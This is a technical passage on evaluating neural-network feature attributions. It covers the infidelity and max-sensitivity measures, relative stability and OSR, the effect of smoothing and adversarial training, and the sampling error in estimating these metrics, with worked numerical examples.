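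They also object that a faithful attribution has to change when the model's behaviour changes. If $x_1$ rises from 2 to 2.1 in the product example, the slope with respect to $x_2$ also rises from 2 to 2.1. A method that kept reporting $(3, 2)$ would be more stable than the gradient but less accurate.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that when an attack changes a picture, the gradient correctly describes the network's slope both before and after the change. The maps differ because the slopes differ, so the fragility is a property of the network. Nielsen and colleagues report that later research reached the same conclusion, tracing manipulated maps to irregular decision boundaries. They want maps to ignore harmless changes but to change clearly when an attack alters the prediction. Max-sensitivity penalises a method for changes in its maps in both cases, unless the evaluator restricts the neighbours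 to those with the same prediction.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. They imagine a classifier that uses both the object and background noise, though the noise matters only in some pictures. A developer debugging the classifier needs to see the noise, even if this makes the explanations unstable. Someone who wants to learn about the objects needs the features that consistently matter, and may want an explanation that is more stable than the model. But an explanation that omits pixels the model used is less faithful to the model, even if it is useful for learning about the objects.

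Another proposal is to test stability only by changing unimportant features, a definition that *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes in its review of earlier work. This avoids penalising an attribution for responding to changes in important features. However, the evaluator must already know which features are unimportant, which is what the attribution is supposed to show.

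### Reading sensitivity beside infidelity

Yeh and colleagues answer both objections by treating sensitivity as only part of an evaluation. They recommend lowering it only in ways that also lower infidelity, which excludes most constant attributions. For example, an attribution of all zeros has a max-sensitivity of zero, but in the product example its infidelity under the three removals is 36, compared with 12 for the gradient.

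They also prove that an attribution much more sensitive than the model must have high infidelity somewhere nearby. Let $A$ be the largest average change in the attribution's predictions $\phi^\top I$ as the input moves within the radius. Let $B$ and $B'$ be the largest average changes in the model's output over the same moves, starting from the original input and from the perturbed inputs $x - I$. If $A$ is larger than $B + B'$, then

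$$\max_{\|u\| \le r} \text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x + u) \ge \left(\frac{A - B - B'}{2}\right)^2$$

The attribution's predictions must match the model's output changes at every point in the neighbourhood, which is impossible if the predictions vary a lot from point to point while the output changes barely vary.

We can check this in the levelled-off network at $x = 1.05$, again with a radius of 0.1. Suppose the only perturbation lowers $x$ by 0.5. The gradient predicts a drop of 0 above $x = 1$ and of 0.5 below it, so $A = 0.5$. The output moves by at most 0.05 near $x = 1.05$ and by at most 0.1 near $x = 0.55$, so the theorem guarantees an infidelity of at least 0.03 somewhere in the neighbourhood. The largest infidelity there is actually about 0.25, just above $x = 1$, where the gradient predicts no change but the output falls by about 0.5.

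The theorem works in only one direction, since low sensitivity does not imply low infidelity. It also does not resolve conflicts between the two measures, such as the one for the Square attribution on ImageNet. The definitions do not specify how much added infidelity is acceptable for a given reduction in sensitivity.

### Dividing by the change in the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, build the model's behaviour into the stability measure instead of adding a second number. They use a small network that separates two rings of points to show why distance between inputs can mislead. The network predicted the same class for a point and some of its neighbours, but its hidden units represented those neighbours more like members of the other class. Agarwal and colleagues argue that because the network reached the same prediction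 in a different way, the attribution should differ too.

Their relative stability measures divide the percentage change in the attribution by a change in the input, in the hidden units or in the output. The output version is

$$\text{ROS}(x) = \max_{y} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\Phi(f, x) - \Phi(f, y)}{\Phi(f, x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\|h(x) - h(y)\|,\; \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

where $h$ gives the model's logits, the division in the numerator is separate for each score, and $y$ ranges over neighbours with the same predicted class. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. As with max-sensitivity, lower values mean more stability. The other two versions replace the change in the logits with the percentage change in the inputs or in the hidden units.

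Using percentage changes removes the problem of scale. The gradient and local-form integrated gradients have the same percentage changes in the product example, so they tie without further adjustment. But a percentage change is undefined if the original score is zero, as the gradient is in the flat part of the levelled-off network, and can be huge if the score is close to zero.

Dividing by the output change can heavily penalise a correct attribution, because a model's slopes can change while its output stays the same. Moving from $(2, 3)$ to about $(2.069, 2.9)$ leaves the product at 6, but the gradient correctly changes from $(3, 2)$ to $(2.9, 2.069)$, or by about 3% in each entry. Since the output has not changed, the denominator is $\epsilon_{\min}$, an arbitrary constant. The ratio is about 48 if $\epsilon_{\min}$ is 0.001 and 480 if it is 0.0001. Dividing by the change in hidden units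 instead avoids this if they reflect the change in slope, but it requires access to the model's internals.

Agarwal and colleagues compared six attribution methods and random scores on data about credit risk, bail and income. For each dataset, they used 100 test cases and 50 perturbed copies of each. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad was the most stable on the hidden-unit and output versions of the stability measure, by 12.7% on average. They set the noise to 0.05 for both SmoothGrad and the perturbations, so SmoothGrad had already averaged over changes of about the size used in the test.

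They also prove that the input version is at most a constant times the hidden-unit version, which is at most a constant times the output version. The constants depend on how much each layer can amplify a change. An attribution that is stable relative to the hidden units is therefore also stable relative to the input, provided the layer between them does not amplify changes too much.

### Choosing neighbours by their output

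Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, change which inputs count as similar. They argue that a stability measure should reveal weaknesses of the attribution method and should not depend on how well the model was trained. Measures that use small random changes to the input don't meet this requirement. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the altered images when uniform noise of up to 0.05 was added to each pixel, and 85% when the noise was up to 0.06.

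In Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), a measure from Kiourti and colleagues, an input is similar to the original if it is within a set distance of it and its logit for the predicted class differs by at most $\delta$. OSR is the average distance between the original's attribution and those of similar inputs, so lower is better. To find similar inputs, they train a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. They train a new pair of networks for every picture, using about 1,500 copies of it as the real images. This takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

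For each of three image datasets, an experiment compared a well-trained model with one trained for only one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both models. Under the older sensitivity measure, integrated gradients ranked last for the well-trained CIFAR-10 model and fourth for the briefly trained one. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation ranked third for the well-trained model and last for the other.

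The older measure in this comparison was from Bhatt and colleagues and takes its neighbours from the dataset, so the result does not show how max-sensitivity would have ranked the methods. Ranking the methods in the same order for every model is also weak evidence that OSR measures the right thing. Its formula does not rescale the attributions, so a method could come last for every model simply because its scores are large. An attribution that is the same for every input still gets a perfect score of zero.

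The similarity condition is loose. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately choose a large $\delta$, and their example images use a value of 5, so the condition does little more than keep the predicted class the same. The term they add to the training objective is smallest when the logit has fallen by $\delta$ or more, so it pushes the generated images away from the original output, and only the other terms counteract this. Even a very small $\delta$ would not ensure that the model behaves the same way at both inputs, as the product example showed.

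Kiourti and colleagues also measured faithfulness, using the correlation between scores and output changes. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful, while integrated gradients was less stable and more faithful. They ask whether stability trades off against faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues had concluded, more optimistically, that moderate smoothing can improve both.

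## How smoothing an attribution affects both measures

Smoothing replaces the attribution for one input with the average of the attributions for many inputs around it. We would expect the result to be more stable but less accurate at the original input, and Yeh and colleagues set out when it need not be less accurate. If $k(x, z)$ is the weight on a nearby input $z$, and the weights add up to 1, the smoothed attribution is

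$$\Phi_k(f, x) = \int \Phi(f, z)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

SmoothGrad is the case where $\Phi$ is the gradient and the weights are Gaussian.

### A gradient that keeps flipping

Yeh and colleagues illustrate their argument with a function of two variables. Let $m$ be the gap $|a - b|$ rounded down to a whole number. (Their printed formula omits the rounding, but their worked values require it.) Then

$$f(a, b) = \begin{cases} \max(a, b) - m/2 & \text{if } m \text{ is even} \\ \min(a, b) + (m+1)/2 & \text{if } m \text{ is odd} \end{cases}$$

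At $(20, 11.9)$ the gap is 8.1, so $m = 8$, the output is 16 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(20, 12.1)$ the gap is 7.9, so $m = 7$, the output is 16.1 and the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Increasing the second feature by 0.2 has moved all the credit from the first feature to the second.

The first gradient implies that $b$ has no effect, but raising $b$ from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the output by 2, from 16 to 18. If this is the only perturbation, the gradient's infidelity is $2^2 = 4$. The average gradient over a large neighbourhood is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which correctly predicts the increase of 2, so its infidelity is zero. The average gradient is the same at nearby inputs, so its max-sensitivity is also zero.

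Averaging works here because the function follows a straight trend, $(a + b)/2$, and its ripples never move the output more than 0.5 away. Averaging the gradient over nearby points smooths out the ripples and recovers the trend. The gradient at a single point is more accurate for changes smaller than the ripples. For example, raising $a$ by 0.05 at $(20, 11.9)$ raises the output by 0.05, as the gradient predicts, while the smoothed scores predict half that.

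The neighbourhood must also be large enough. Yeh and colleagues average over an "enormous ball", although letting each feature vary by 1 in either direction already gives exactly $(0.5, 0.5)$ at this input. If each feature varies by only 0.2 in either direction, the result is about $(0.72, 0.28)$ at $(20, 11.9)$ and still $(1, 0)$ at $(20, 11.5)$, where the neighbourhood contains no flip.

Smoothing leaves the gradients of some functions unchanged. In the product example, the gradient at $(y_1, y_2)$ is $(y_2, y_1)$, so its average over any symmetric neighbourhood of $(2, 3)$ is $(3, 2)$, the same as the gradient at $(2, 3)$.

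### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 4.1 concerns sensitivity:

$$\text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}}(\Phi_k, f, x, r) \le \int \text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}}(\Phi, f, z, r)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

The smoothed attribution's max-sensitivity at $x$ is at most the weighted average of the original attribution's max-sensitivity at the surrounding inputs. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that the weights depend only on the difference between $z$ and $x$, which is true of Gaussian weights and of uniform weights over a box.

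Because the bound is an average over the neighbourhood, smoothing can make an attribution less stable at a particular input. For example, the gradient of the levelled-off network drops from 1 to 0 at $x = 1$. Suppose the sensitivity radius is 0.1 and the smoothing is uniform over 0.2 on either side. At $x = 1.05$, smoothing lowers the gradient's max-sensitivity from 1 to 0.25. At $x = 1.15$, where the jump is outside the sensitivity radius, smoothing raises max-sensitivity from 0 to 0.25.

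Theorem 4.2 concerns infidelity and depends on two constants. Let $\Delta_x(I) = f(x) - f(x - I)$ be the drop in output at $x$, and let $e = \Phi(f, z)^\top I - \Delta_x(I)$ be the error when we use the attribution from a neighbour $z$ to predict that drop. Writing $\mathbb{E}_z$ for the average with weights $k(x, z)$, the constants are

$$C_1 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}_I\mathbb{E}_z\left[(\Delta_z(I) - \Delta_x(I))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_I\mathbb{E}_z[e^2]}, \qquad C_2 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}_I\left[(\mathbb{E}_z[e])^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_I\mathbb{E}_z[e^2]}$$

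$C_1$ is small if the model responds to the perturbations in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood, compared with the size of the attributions' errors. $C_2$ is small if the neighbours' errors have different signs and cancel in the average. It can never exceed 1. The theorem is

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi_k, f, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \text{INFD}(\Phi, f, z)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

Yeh and colleagues require $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, but this condition is too weak. The denominator is positive only if $C_1$ is below 1/4. At 0.71 it is negative, so the theorem would give infidelity a negative upper bound, which is impossible for an average of squares. Using the triangle inequality in the proof changes the denominator to $(1 - \sqrt{C_1})^2$, which works for any $C_1$ below 1.

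Even with a valid $C_1$, the bound guarantees an improvement only if $C_2$ is smaller than the denominator. For example, if $C_1$ is 0.04, $C_2$ must be below 0.6 in the original version. The improvement is also measured against the average infidelity of the neighbours, which Yeh and colleagues say is usually very close to the infidelity at $x$.

The two-variable function satisfies these conditions perfectly if $a$ is well above $b$ and the perturbation raises $b$ by 4. The output then rises by 2 at every nearby input, so $C_1$ is zero. Half of the neighbouring gradients predict a rise of 0 and the other half predict a rise of 4, so their errors cancel and $C_2$ is also zero. Yeh and colleagues do not report either constant for a real network, so the theorem explains how smoothing could help but does not establish that it does.

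Later summaries make the result sound more general than it is. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the properties of explanations, describes a "guaranteed increase in faithfulness" under some assumptions. Sarpong and Commey write that smoothing does not worsen infidelity under the paper's stated conditions. Ensuring this requires a small enough $C_2$ as well as the condition on $C_1$.

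Theorem C.1, the lower bound of $((A - B - B')/2)^2$ from the previous section, is a reason to expect the two measures to improve together. At $(20, 11.9)$, with a radius of 0.1, the gradient's prediction for raising $b$ by 4 can change by $A = 4$, while $B$ and $B'$ are at most 0.1 each. Some input within the radius must therefore have an infidelity of at least 3.61, which is close to the actual value of 4.

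Yeh and colleagues link this theorem to max-sensitivity by showing that

$$A \le \mathbb{E}[\|I\|] \cdot \text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}}(\Phi, f, x, r)$$

This is only an upper limit on $A$. An attribution can have high max-sensitivity and a small $A$ if its scores change in ways that the perturbations do not test. In that case, the theorem implies nothing about its infidelity.

### Smoothing on image classifiers

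Yeh and colleagues smoothed three methods with uniform weights over a box extending 0.2 in each direction, twice the radius of their sensitivity test. As in their other comparisons, they rescaled every attribution before computing either measure, so smoothing could not improve the results just by shrinking the scores. The table gives averages over 50 images, before and after smoothing.

| Test | Measure | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
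|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, local form | Sensitivity | 0.86 → 0.23 | 0.77 → 0.22 | 0.85 → 0.23 |
| | Infidelity | 4.12 → 1.84 | 2.75 → 1.52 | 4.13 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, global form | Sensitivity | 0.56 → 0.28 | 0.47 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.29 |
| | Infidelity | 2.38 → 1.89 | 1.88 → 1.72 | 2.38 → 1.88 |
| CIFAR-10, global form | Sensitivity | 1.15 → 1.15 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 1.18 → 1.15 |
| | Infidelity | 15.99 → 13.94 | 16.03 → 15.90 | 15.99 → 13.93 |
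| ImageNet, global form | Sensitivity | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.93 → 0.48 | 1.09 → 0.41 |
| | Infidelity | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

In the paper's table, smoothing improves both measures for ten of the twelve combinations of method and dataset, and makes neither measure worse for any of them. The gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 and guided backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet stay the same to two decimal places. The introduction's claim of an improvement "in most cases" is therefore more accurate than the experimental section's claim that smoothing improves both measures for every method on every dataset.

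The evidence that smoothing lowers infidelity comes mainly from MNIST, where it more than halved infidelity for the local-form gradient. On ImageNet, smoothing roughly halved the sensitivity of all three methods but lowered infidelity by 0.01 at most. Yeh and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between images, so a change that small could be due to chance. The ImageNet results still favor smoothing, because it made the attributions much more stable without measurably raising infidelity.

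The unchanged sensitivity on CIFAR-10 does not contradict Theorem 4.1, because the theorem concerns raw scores and these attributions were scaled to unit length. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, and scaling it back to unit length enlarges the remaining differences. A sensitivity of 1.15 is high on this scale, where two attributions at right angles are 1.41 apart.

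In a separate experiment on MNIST, Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0. Sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. Infidelity doesn't rise again for the two-variable function as long as $a$ stays well above $b$, because the function's trend is a straight line and a wider average still describes it. A digit classifier is nonlinear at larger scales too, and if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 2 mostly averages over inputs that are not valid images. Neither theorem gives the best radius, so an evaluator has to find it by measuring infidelity, and it may change with the perturbation distribution.

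### Later evidence of a trade-off

Tan and Tian (2023), however, prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that smoothing a non-robust model makes its explanations strictly more robust but may make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and support it with experiments on six explanation methods. They say they are the first to introduce it, although *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* had already derived a trade-off between the accuracy and robustness of saliency maps.

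Much of the disagreement with Yeh and colleagues comes from the definition of faithfulness. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) state in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* that Tan and Tian's metric, with Gaussian perturbations and Euclidean distance, is equivalent to measuring how closely an attribution matches the gradient. Ye and Farnia (2024) use a similar definition in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps. On this definition, the original map is perfectly faithful and smoothing can only make it less so. In the two-variable function, the change from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$ counts as a loss of fidelity, even though it reduced infidelity from 4 to 0.

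The appropriate definition depends on the question, as did the choice of perturbations for infidelity. Someone who wants the model's exact slope at an input should not smooth. Ye and Farnia, like Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, would put fidelity first for debugging and stability first for discovering patterns in the world. Ye and Farnia use "stability" to mean that the maps should not depend on which training examples the network saw.

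They tested this by training two networks on separate halves of ImageNet and comparing their attribution maps for the same images. Smoothing doubled the average overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels from 0.061 for the gradient to 0.122, which is still very low, since identical sets would score 1. This test differs from max-sensitivity, which keeps the model fixed and changes the input.

Tadesse and colleagues found cases where smoothing makes an attribution less faithful without making it more robust. They measured faithfulness by the distance from the gradient, and robustness by how much the attributions differ across a grid of inputs. In one case, the function is a sum of cubes, so the gradient for each feature is $3x^2$. SmoothGrad averages this over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\delta$, which gives $3x^2 + 3\delta^2$. Wider smoothing moves every score further from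 the gradient, but by the same amount at every input, so the differences between inputs stay the same.

For a sum of exponentials, smoothing made both measures worse because it multiplies every score by $e^{\delta^2/2}$, which also enlarges the differences between scores. This happens only with raw scores. Yeh and colleagues' scaling would remove the multiplier and leave both measures unchanged.

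How stable an attribution appears also depends on how we compare two attributions. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) tested smoothed gradients and integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 against deliberate attacks. Smoothing did not always help when the comparison used pixel rankings or the overlap between top-scoring pixels. The paper says its results differ from earlier work because that work used the straight-line distance between the score vectors. As in Ghorbani and colleagues' test with random noise, tiny changes in the scores can reorder many pixels.

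*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) introduces MeTFA, a smoothing method that combines random sampling with a statistical test. MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on the usual metrics but raised it on versions of those metrics designed to be robust to noise.

An improvement on both measures does not guarantee a useful attribution. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) computed infidelity and max-sensitivity on 184 images for a network that detects AI-generated images. The comparison included constant maps, which do not depend on the image.

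| Attribution | Infidelity | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3.31 | 0.91–1.09 |
| Grad-CAM for transformers | 2.14 | 0.91–1.09 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.22 | 0.91–1.09 |
| Constant maps | about 1.1–1.2 | 0.00 |

(The paper gives a single range of sensitivities for all three real methods. Both versions of Grad-CAM compute coarse maps from a network's internal activations.) Replacing any of these attributions with a constant map would improve both numbers, so it would satisfy Yeh and colleagues' advice to lower sensitivity only when infidelity also falls. An evaluator who smooths attributions that score this badly should check that the result also beats a constant map.

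### Changing the model instead

SmoothGrad can be seen as the exact gradient of a different model. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) shows that averaging the model's gradient over Gaussian noise gives the same result as averaging its outputs over that noise and then taking the gradient. SmoothGrad therefore loses faithfulness when it is used to explain the original model instead of the averaged one.

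Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call the difference between the two models' gradients the explanation gap. They estimate it from the change in a map's graininess, measured by its average spatial frequency. For a ReLU network trained on photographs, SmoothGrad reduced the graininess from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. For a network trained with a smooth function in place of the ReLUs, the plain gradient had a graininess of only 0.202, and the gap for SmoothGrad was 0.005.

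The second network therefore had cleaner maps without any smoothing afterwards. However, the estimate is indirect, because two equally grainy maps can highlight different pixels. It also does not test whether the scores predict changes in output.

Yeh and colleagues give a mathematical reason to prefer models with little curvature, meaning models whose slopes change slowly. If the curvature (the norm of the matrix of second derivatives) is at most $L$ over the relevant region, then for the gradient

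$$\text{INFD} \le \frac{L^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|I\|^4\right], \qquad \text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}} \le L\,r$$

Lower curvature lowers both bounds, although the first can be loose. In the product example, where $L = 1$, the first bound is about 44 under the three removals, while the gradient's infidelity is 12.

They suggest reducing curvature with adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs altered within a small limit to mislead it as much as possible. They prove that the loss on these inputs is at most the ordinary loss plus a penalty for steep slopes and a penalty for curvature. This makes the method plausible but does not prove that it reduces curvature, since lowering the loss on altered inputs need not lower its upper bound.

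Their experiment compared an ordinary digit classifier with an adversarially trained one, using global-form attributions.

| Attribution | Sensitivity, ordinary | Sensitivity, adversarial | Infidelity, ordinary | Infidelity, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.32 | 0.21 | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 1.82 | 0.13 | 1.88 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.05 | 0.16 | 1.78 | 0.21 |
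| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| Square | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

Every number is lower for the adversarially trained network, but the size of the gradient's improvement is doubtful. Its sensitivity on the ordinary MNIST network is listed as 2.32 in this comparison but 0.56 in the paper's main results, while the values for SHAP and Square are the same in both places. Two vectors of unit length can be at most 2 apart, so 2.32 cannot come from attributions scaled as the paper describes. The results for SHAP and Square are more credible. Sensitivity falls by about a third for SHAP and about half for Square.

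Raw infidelities are unsuitable for comparing two models, so it is better to compare each attribution with Square, which has the lowest infidelity on both networks. The gradient's infidelity is about 5 times Square's on the ordinary network and 6 times on the second, so the gradient did not become more faithful relative to Square. Smoothing also had almost no effect on infidelity on the second network, as we would expect if that network's gradient already varied little.

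Tan and Tian support the general approach by proving that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations "for free". *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training made gradient maps sparser and more stable relative to changes in the input. However, it could also make them less stable relative to changes in the output, the measure that Agarwal and colleagues introduced. This may be because a robust model's output barely changes, so the measure divides by a smaller number.

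The paper's remedy is to smooth the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training, which improved stability and kept the maps sparse. People also rated the resulting explanations as more sufficient and trustworthy, but such ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

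## Estimating the two measures from samples

An image classifier has too many possible perturbations and nearby inputs to test them all, so evaluators estimate both measures from random samples. They average the sampled values to estimate infidelity, which introduces no systematic error. For max-sensitivity they take the largest sampled value, which is almost always below the true maximum.

### The two algorithms

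Estimating infidelity requires the model $f$, the input $x$, an already computed attribution $\phi$ in local form, a perturbation distribution and a number of draws $N$.

1. Run the model on $x$ and store the output $f(x)$.
2. Draw a perturbation $I$.
3. Run the model on $x - I$ and record the actual drop, $f(x) - f(x - I)$.
4. Compute the predicted drop, $\phi^\top I$.
5. Square the gap between the two drops.
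6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are $N$ squared gaps, and return their average.

This takes $N + 1$ runs of the model. Evaluating a second attribution for the same input needs no additional runs, because step 3 does not involve $\phi$. InterpretDL, a library of explanation tools, stores the output changes for this reason.

For max-sensitivity, the evaluator needs the attribution method $\Phi$ itself and a radius $r$.

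1. Compute the attribution at $x$ and scale it to unit length.
2. Draw a point $y$ in which every feature is within $r$ of its value in $x$.
3. Run the attribution method on $y$ and scale the result to unit length.
4. Measure the distance between the two attributions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $N$ distances, and return the largest.

Estimating max-sensitivity from $N$ draws takes $N + 1$ runs of the attribution method, each of which may involve many runs of the model. Yeh and colleagues used 1,000 draws for infidelity, and 50 draws with a radius of 0.1 for max-sensitivity. Their smoothed attributions average over 200 nearby points, so measuring the max-sensitivity of the smoothed gradient takes 51 × 200 = 10,200 gradient computations per image. For smoothed integrated gradients, it takes at least 204,000, assuming 20 steps along each path. Measuring the infidelity of either attribution,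 once it has been computed, takes 1,001 runs of the model.

### How many draws infidelity needs

The typical error of an average of $N$ draws is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by $\sqrt{N}$, so reducing this error tenfold takes a hundred times as many draws. In the product example under the three removals, the gradient's squared gaps are 0, 0 and 36, with a standard deviation of about 17. The gradient's true infidelity is 12, and the typical error of the estimate is 5.4 with ten draws and 0.54 with 1,000.

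Ten draws are sometimes too few to rank two attributions correctly. The gradient's true infidelity is twice that of integrated gradients, but its estimated infidelity is lower if fewer than two of the ten draws remove both features. This happens about 10% of the time, and the two estimates tie another 20% of the time. With 1,000 draws, a wrong ranking is practically impossible.

Captum, a widely used library of explanation tools for PyTorch, uses ten draws by default. *Enhancing Explainable AI* (2024) used Captum to compare a new method with the two methods it combines, and reported that infidelity varied a lot even for the same image. The methods may differ that much, or the number of draws may have been too small. Repeating the calculation with fresh draws would help distinguish these explanations.

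Fitting an attribution takes more draws than scoring one. Yeh and colleagues used 20,000 draws to compute optimal attributions such as Square. An attribution fitted to a small sample can match that sample well and still predict the effects of other perturbations badly. In the product example, if we fit the two scores to two different removals, they predict both drops perfectly. Their estimated infidelity on that sample is zero, but their true infidelity is 12, three times the lowest possible value.

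### Optimal scaling

Some methods produce scores whose overall size has no clear meaning. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards part of the gradient signal, so there is no reason to expect its scores to have the right units. To compare methods fairly, Yeh and colleagues multiply each attribution by the single number $\beta$ that gives it the lowest infidelity. (A comment in the source code of InterpretDL describes this step as missing from the paper. The paper's appendix does mention it, but without a formula.)

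Let $p = \phi^\top I$ be the predicted drop and $\Delta$ the actual one. The infidelity of the scaled attribution is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\beta p - \Delta)^2] = \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[p^2] - 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[p\Delta] + \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p\Delta]}{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}$$

The actual drop is 6 for each of the three removals. The gradient predicts 6, 6 and 12, so $\mathbb{E}[p\Delta] = 48$, $\mathbb{E}[p^2] = 72$ and $\beta = 2/3$. Integrated gradients predicts 3, 3 and 6, so $\beta = 24/18 = 4/3$. In global form, scaling turns $(6, 6)$ and $(3, 3)$ into the same attribution, $(4, 4)$, which is optimal for these perturbations and has an infidelity of 4.

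Before scaling, the gradient's infidelity was 12 and that of integrated gradients was 6. The difference was informative, because the gradient overstates the effect of removing both features. Anyone who reads the scores as amounts needs to know about the overstatement, but someone who only wants the features' relative importance may not.

Substituting $\beta$ back into the infidelity gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\,(1 - \rho^2), \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p\Delta]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[p^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]}}$$

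The first factor is the infidelity of an all-zero attribution. $\rho$ is a correlation computed without first subtracting the averages, and it equals $\sqrt{8/9}$, or about 0.94, for both methods here. Infidelity was supposed to detect errors of scale that a correlation misses, but with optimal scaling it no longer detects them.

Because $\rho$ is squared, the scaled score is also the same for an attribution and its negative. The negative of the gradient, $(-6, -6)$ in global form, predicts that removing either feature raises the output. Its unscaled infidelity is 204, far worse than the 36 for all zeros. But its scaling factor of $-2/3$ turns it into $(4, 4)$, so its scaled infidelity is 4, the same as the optimum's. For a rejected loan applicant, the same reversal would present the application's strongest points as the reasons for the rejection.

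Captum and Attribench, a library for benchmarking attributions, both compute a separate factor for each input. A method could therefore reverse the signs of its attributions on every second image without changing its average score. An evaluator can guard against this by reporting the factors or by replacing negative ones with zero. With the replacement, the negative of the gradient would score 36, the same as no explanation.

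Scaling also makes estimated infidelity too low when the sample is small, because the factor is fitted to the same draws used to compute the score. Suppose an attribution's predictions are random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero, unrelated to the model's output. After optimal scaling, its estimated infidelity is on average a tenth lower than that of an all-zero attribution with ten draws, and a thousandth lower with 1,000.

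### Why a sampled maximum is too low

If every draw lies within the radius, the largest sampled distance can't exceed the true maximum. The gap between them depends on how much of the neighbourhood contains large changes. In the product example, the gradient's raw max-sensitivity with a radius of 0.1 is 0.141, and the largest distance among 50 draws is typically about 0.13. With only two features, some of the draws are almost certain to land near a corner of the box, where the change is largest.

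A photograph has far more features. Suppose a colour image has $d = 150{,}528$ values, and that an attribution changes only when the whole picture becomes brighter or darker. If $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$, let the attribution change by

$$\frac{\left|\sum_i \delta_i\right|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The change is largest when every value rises by the full radius $r$. The sum is then $dr$, and the attribution changes by $r\sqrt{d}$, or about $388r$.

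Random draws almost never come near this point. If each $\delta_i$ is uniform between $-r$ and $r$, about half the values rise and half fall, and their effects on the average brightness nearly cancel. The sum of the $\delta_i$ has a standard deviation of $r\sqrt{d/3}$, so the attribution typically changes by about $r/\sqrt{3}$, or $0.58r$. The largest change in 50 draws is usually about 2.5 standard deviations from zero, so the estimate is about $1.4r$, less than 1/200 of the true maximum.

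More draws hardly help.

| Draws | Typical estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1r |
| 50 | 1.4r |
| 200 | 1.7r |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9r |
| True maximum | 388r |

A published max-sensitivity therefore depends partly on the number of draws. An estimate from 200 draws is likely to be higher than one from ten, even if the attributions are equally stable.

The shortfall differs between methods, so sampling can rank them incorrectly. For example, a second attribution might change by 0.01 times the straight-line distance that the input moves, regardless of direction. Its true max-sensitivity is $3.9r$. A random draw moves the input by about $224r$, so the sampled estimate is $2.2r$, more than half of the true value. The sampled estimates therefore make the brightness attribution look more stable, at $1.4r$ against $2.2r$, although its true max-sensitivity is 100 times as high.

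### Searching for the worst case

Alternatively, an optimiser can search for the largest change, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did for their Lipschitz ratio and Ghorbani and colleagues did in their attacks on saliency maps. The optimiser starts from a random neighbour and moves each input value in the direction that increases the change. In the brightness example, all values should move in the same direction, so a single step to the edge of the box finds the full $388r$.

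Real networks are harder to search. The search can get stuck at a local maximum. With the plain gradient of a ReLU network, it may have no initial direction to follow, because the gradient is constant between jumps. One workaround is to search on a copy of the network with smooth units, then test the resulting inputs on the original.

A search, like random sampling, gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, so a high value proves that the attribution is unstable at that input, but a low value doesn't prove that it is stable. The more useful estimate depends on the threat. Random draws are a reasonable model of camera noise, and their average may describe its effects better than the maximum. If someone might deliberately manipulate the picture, only a search is relevant.

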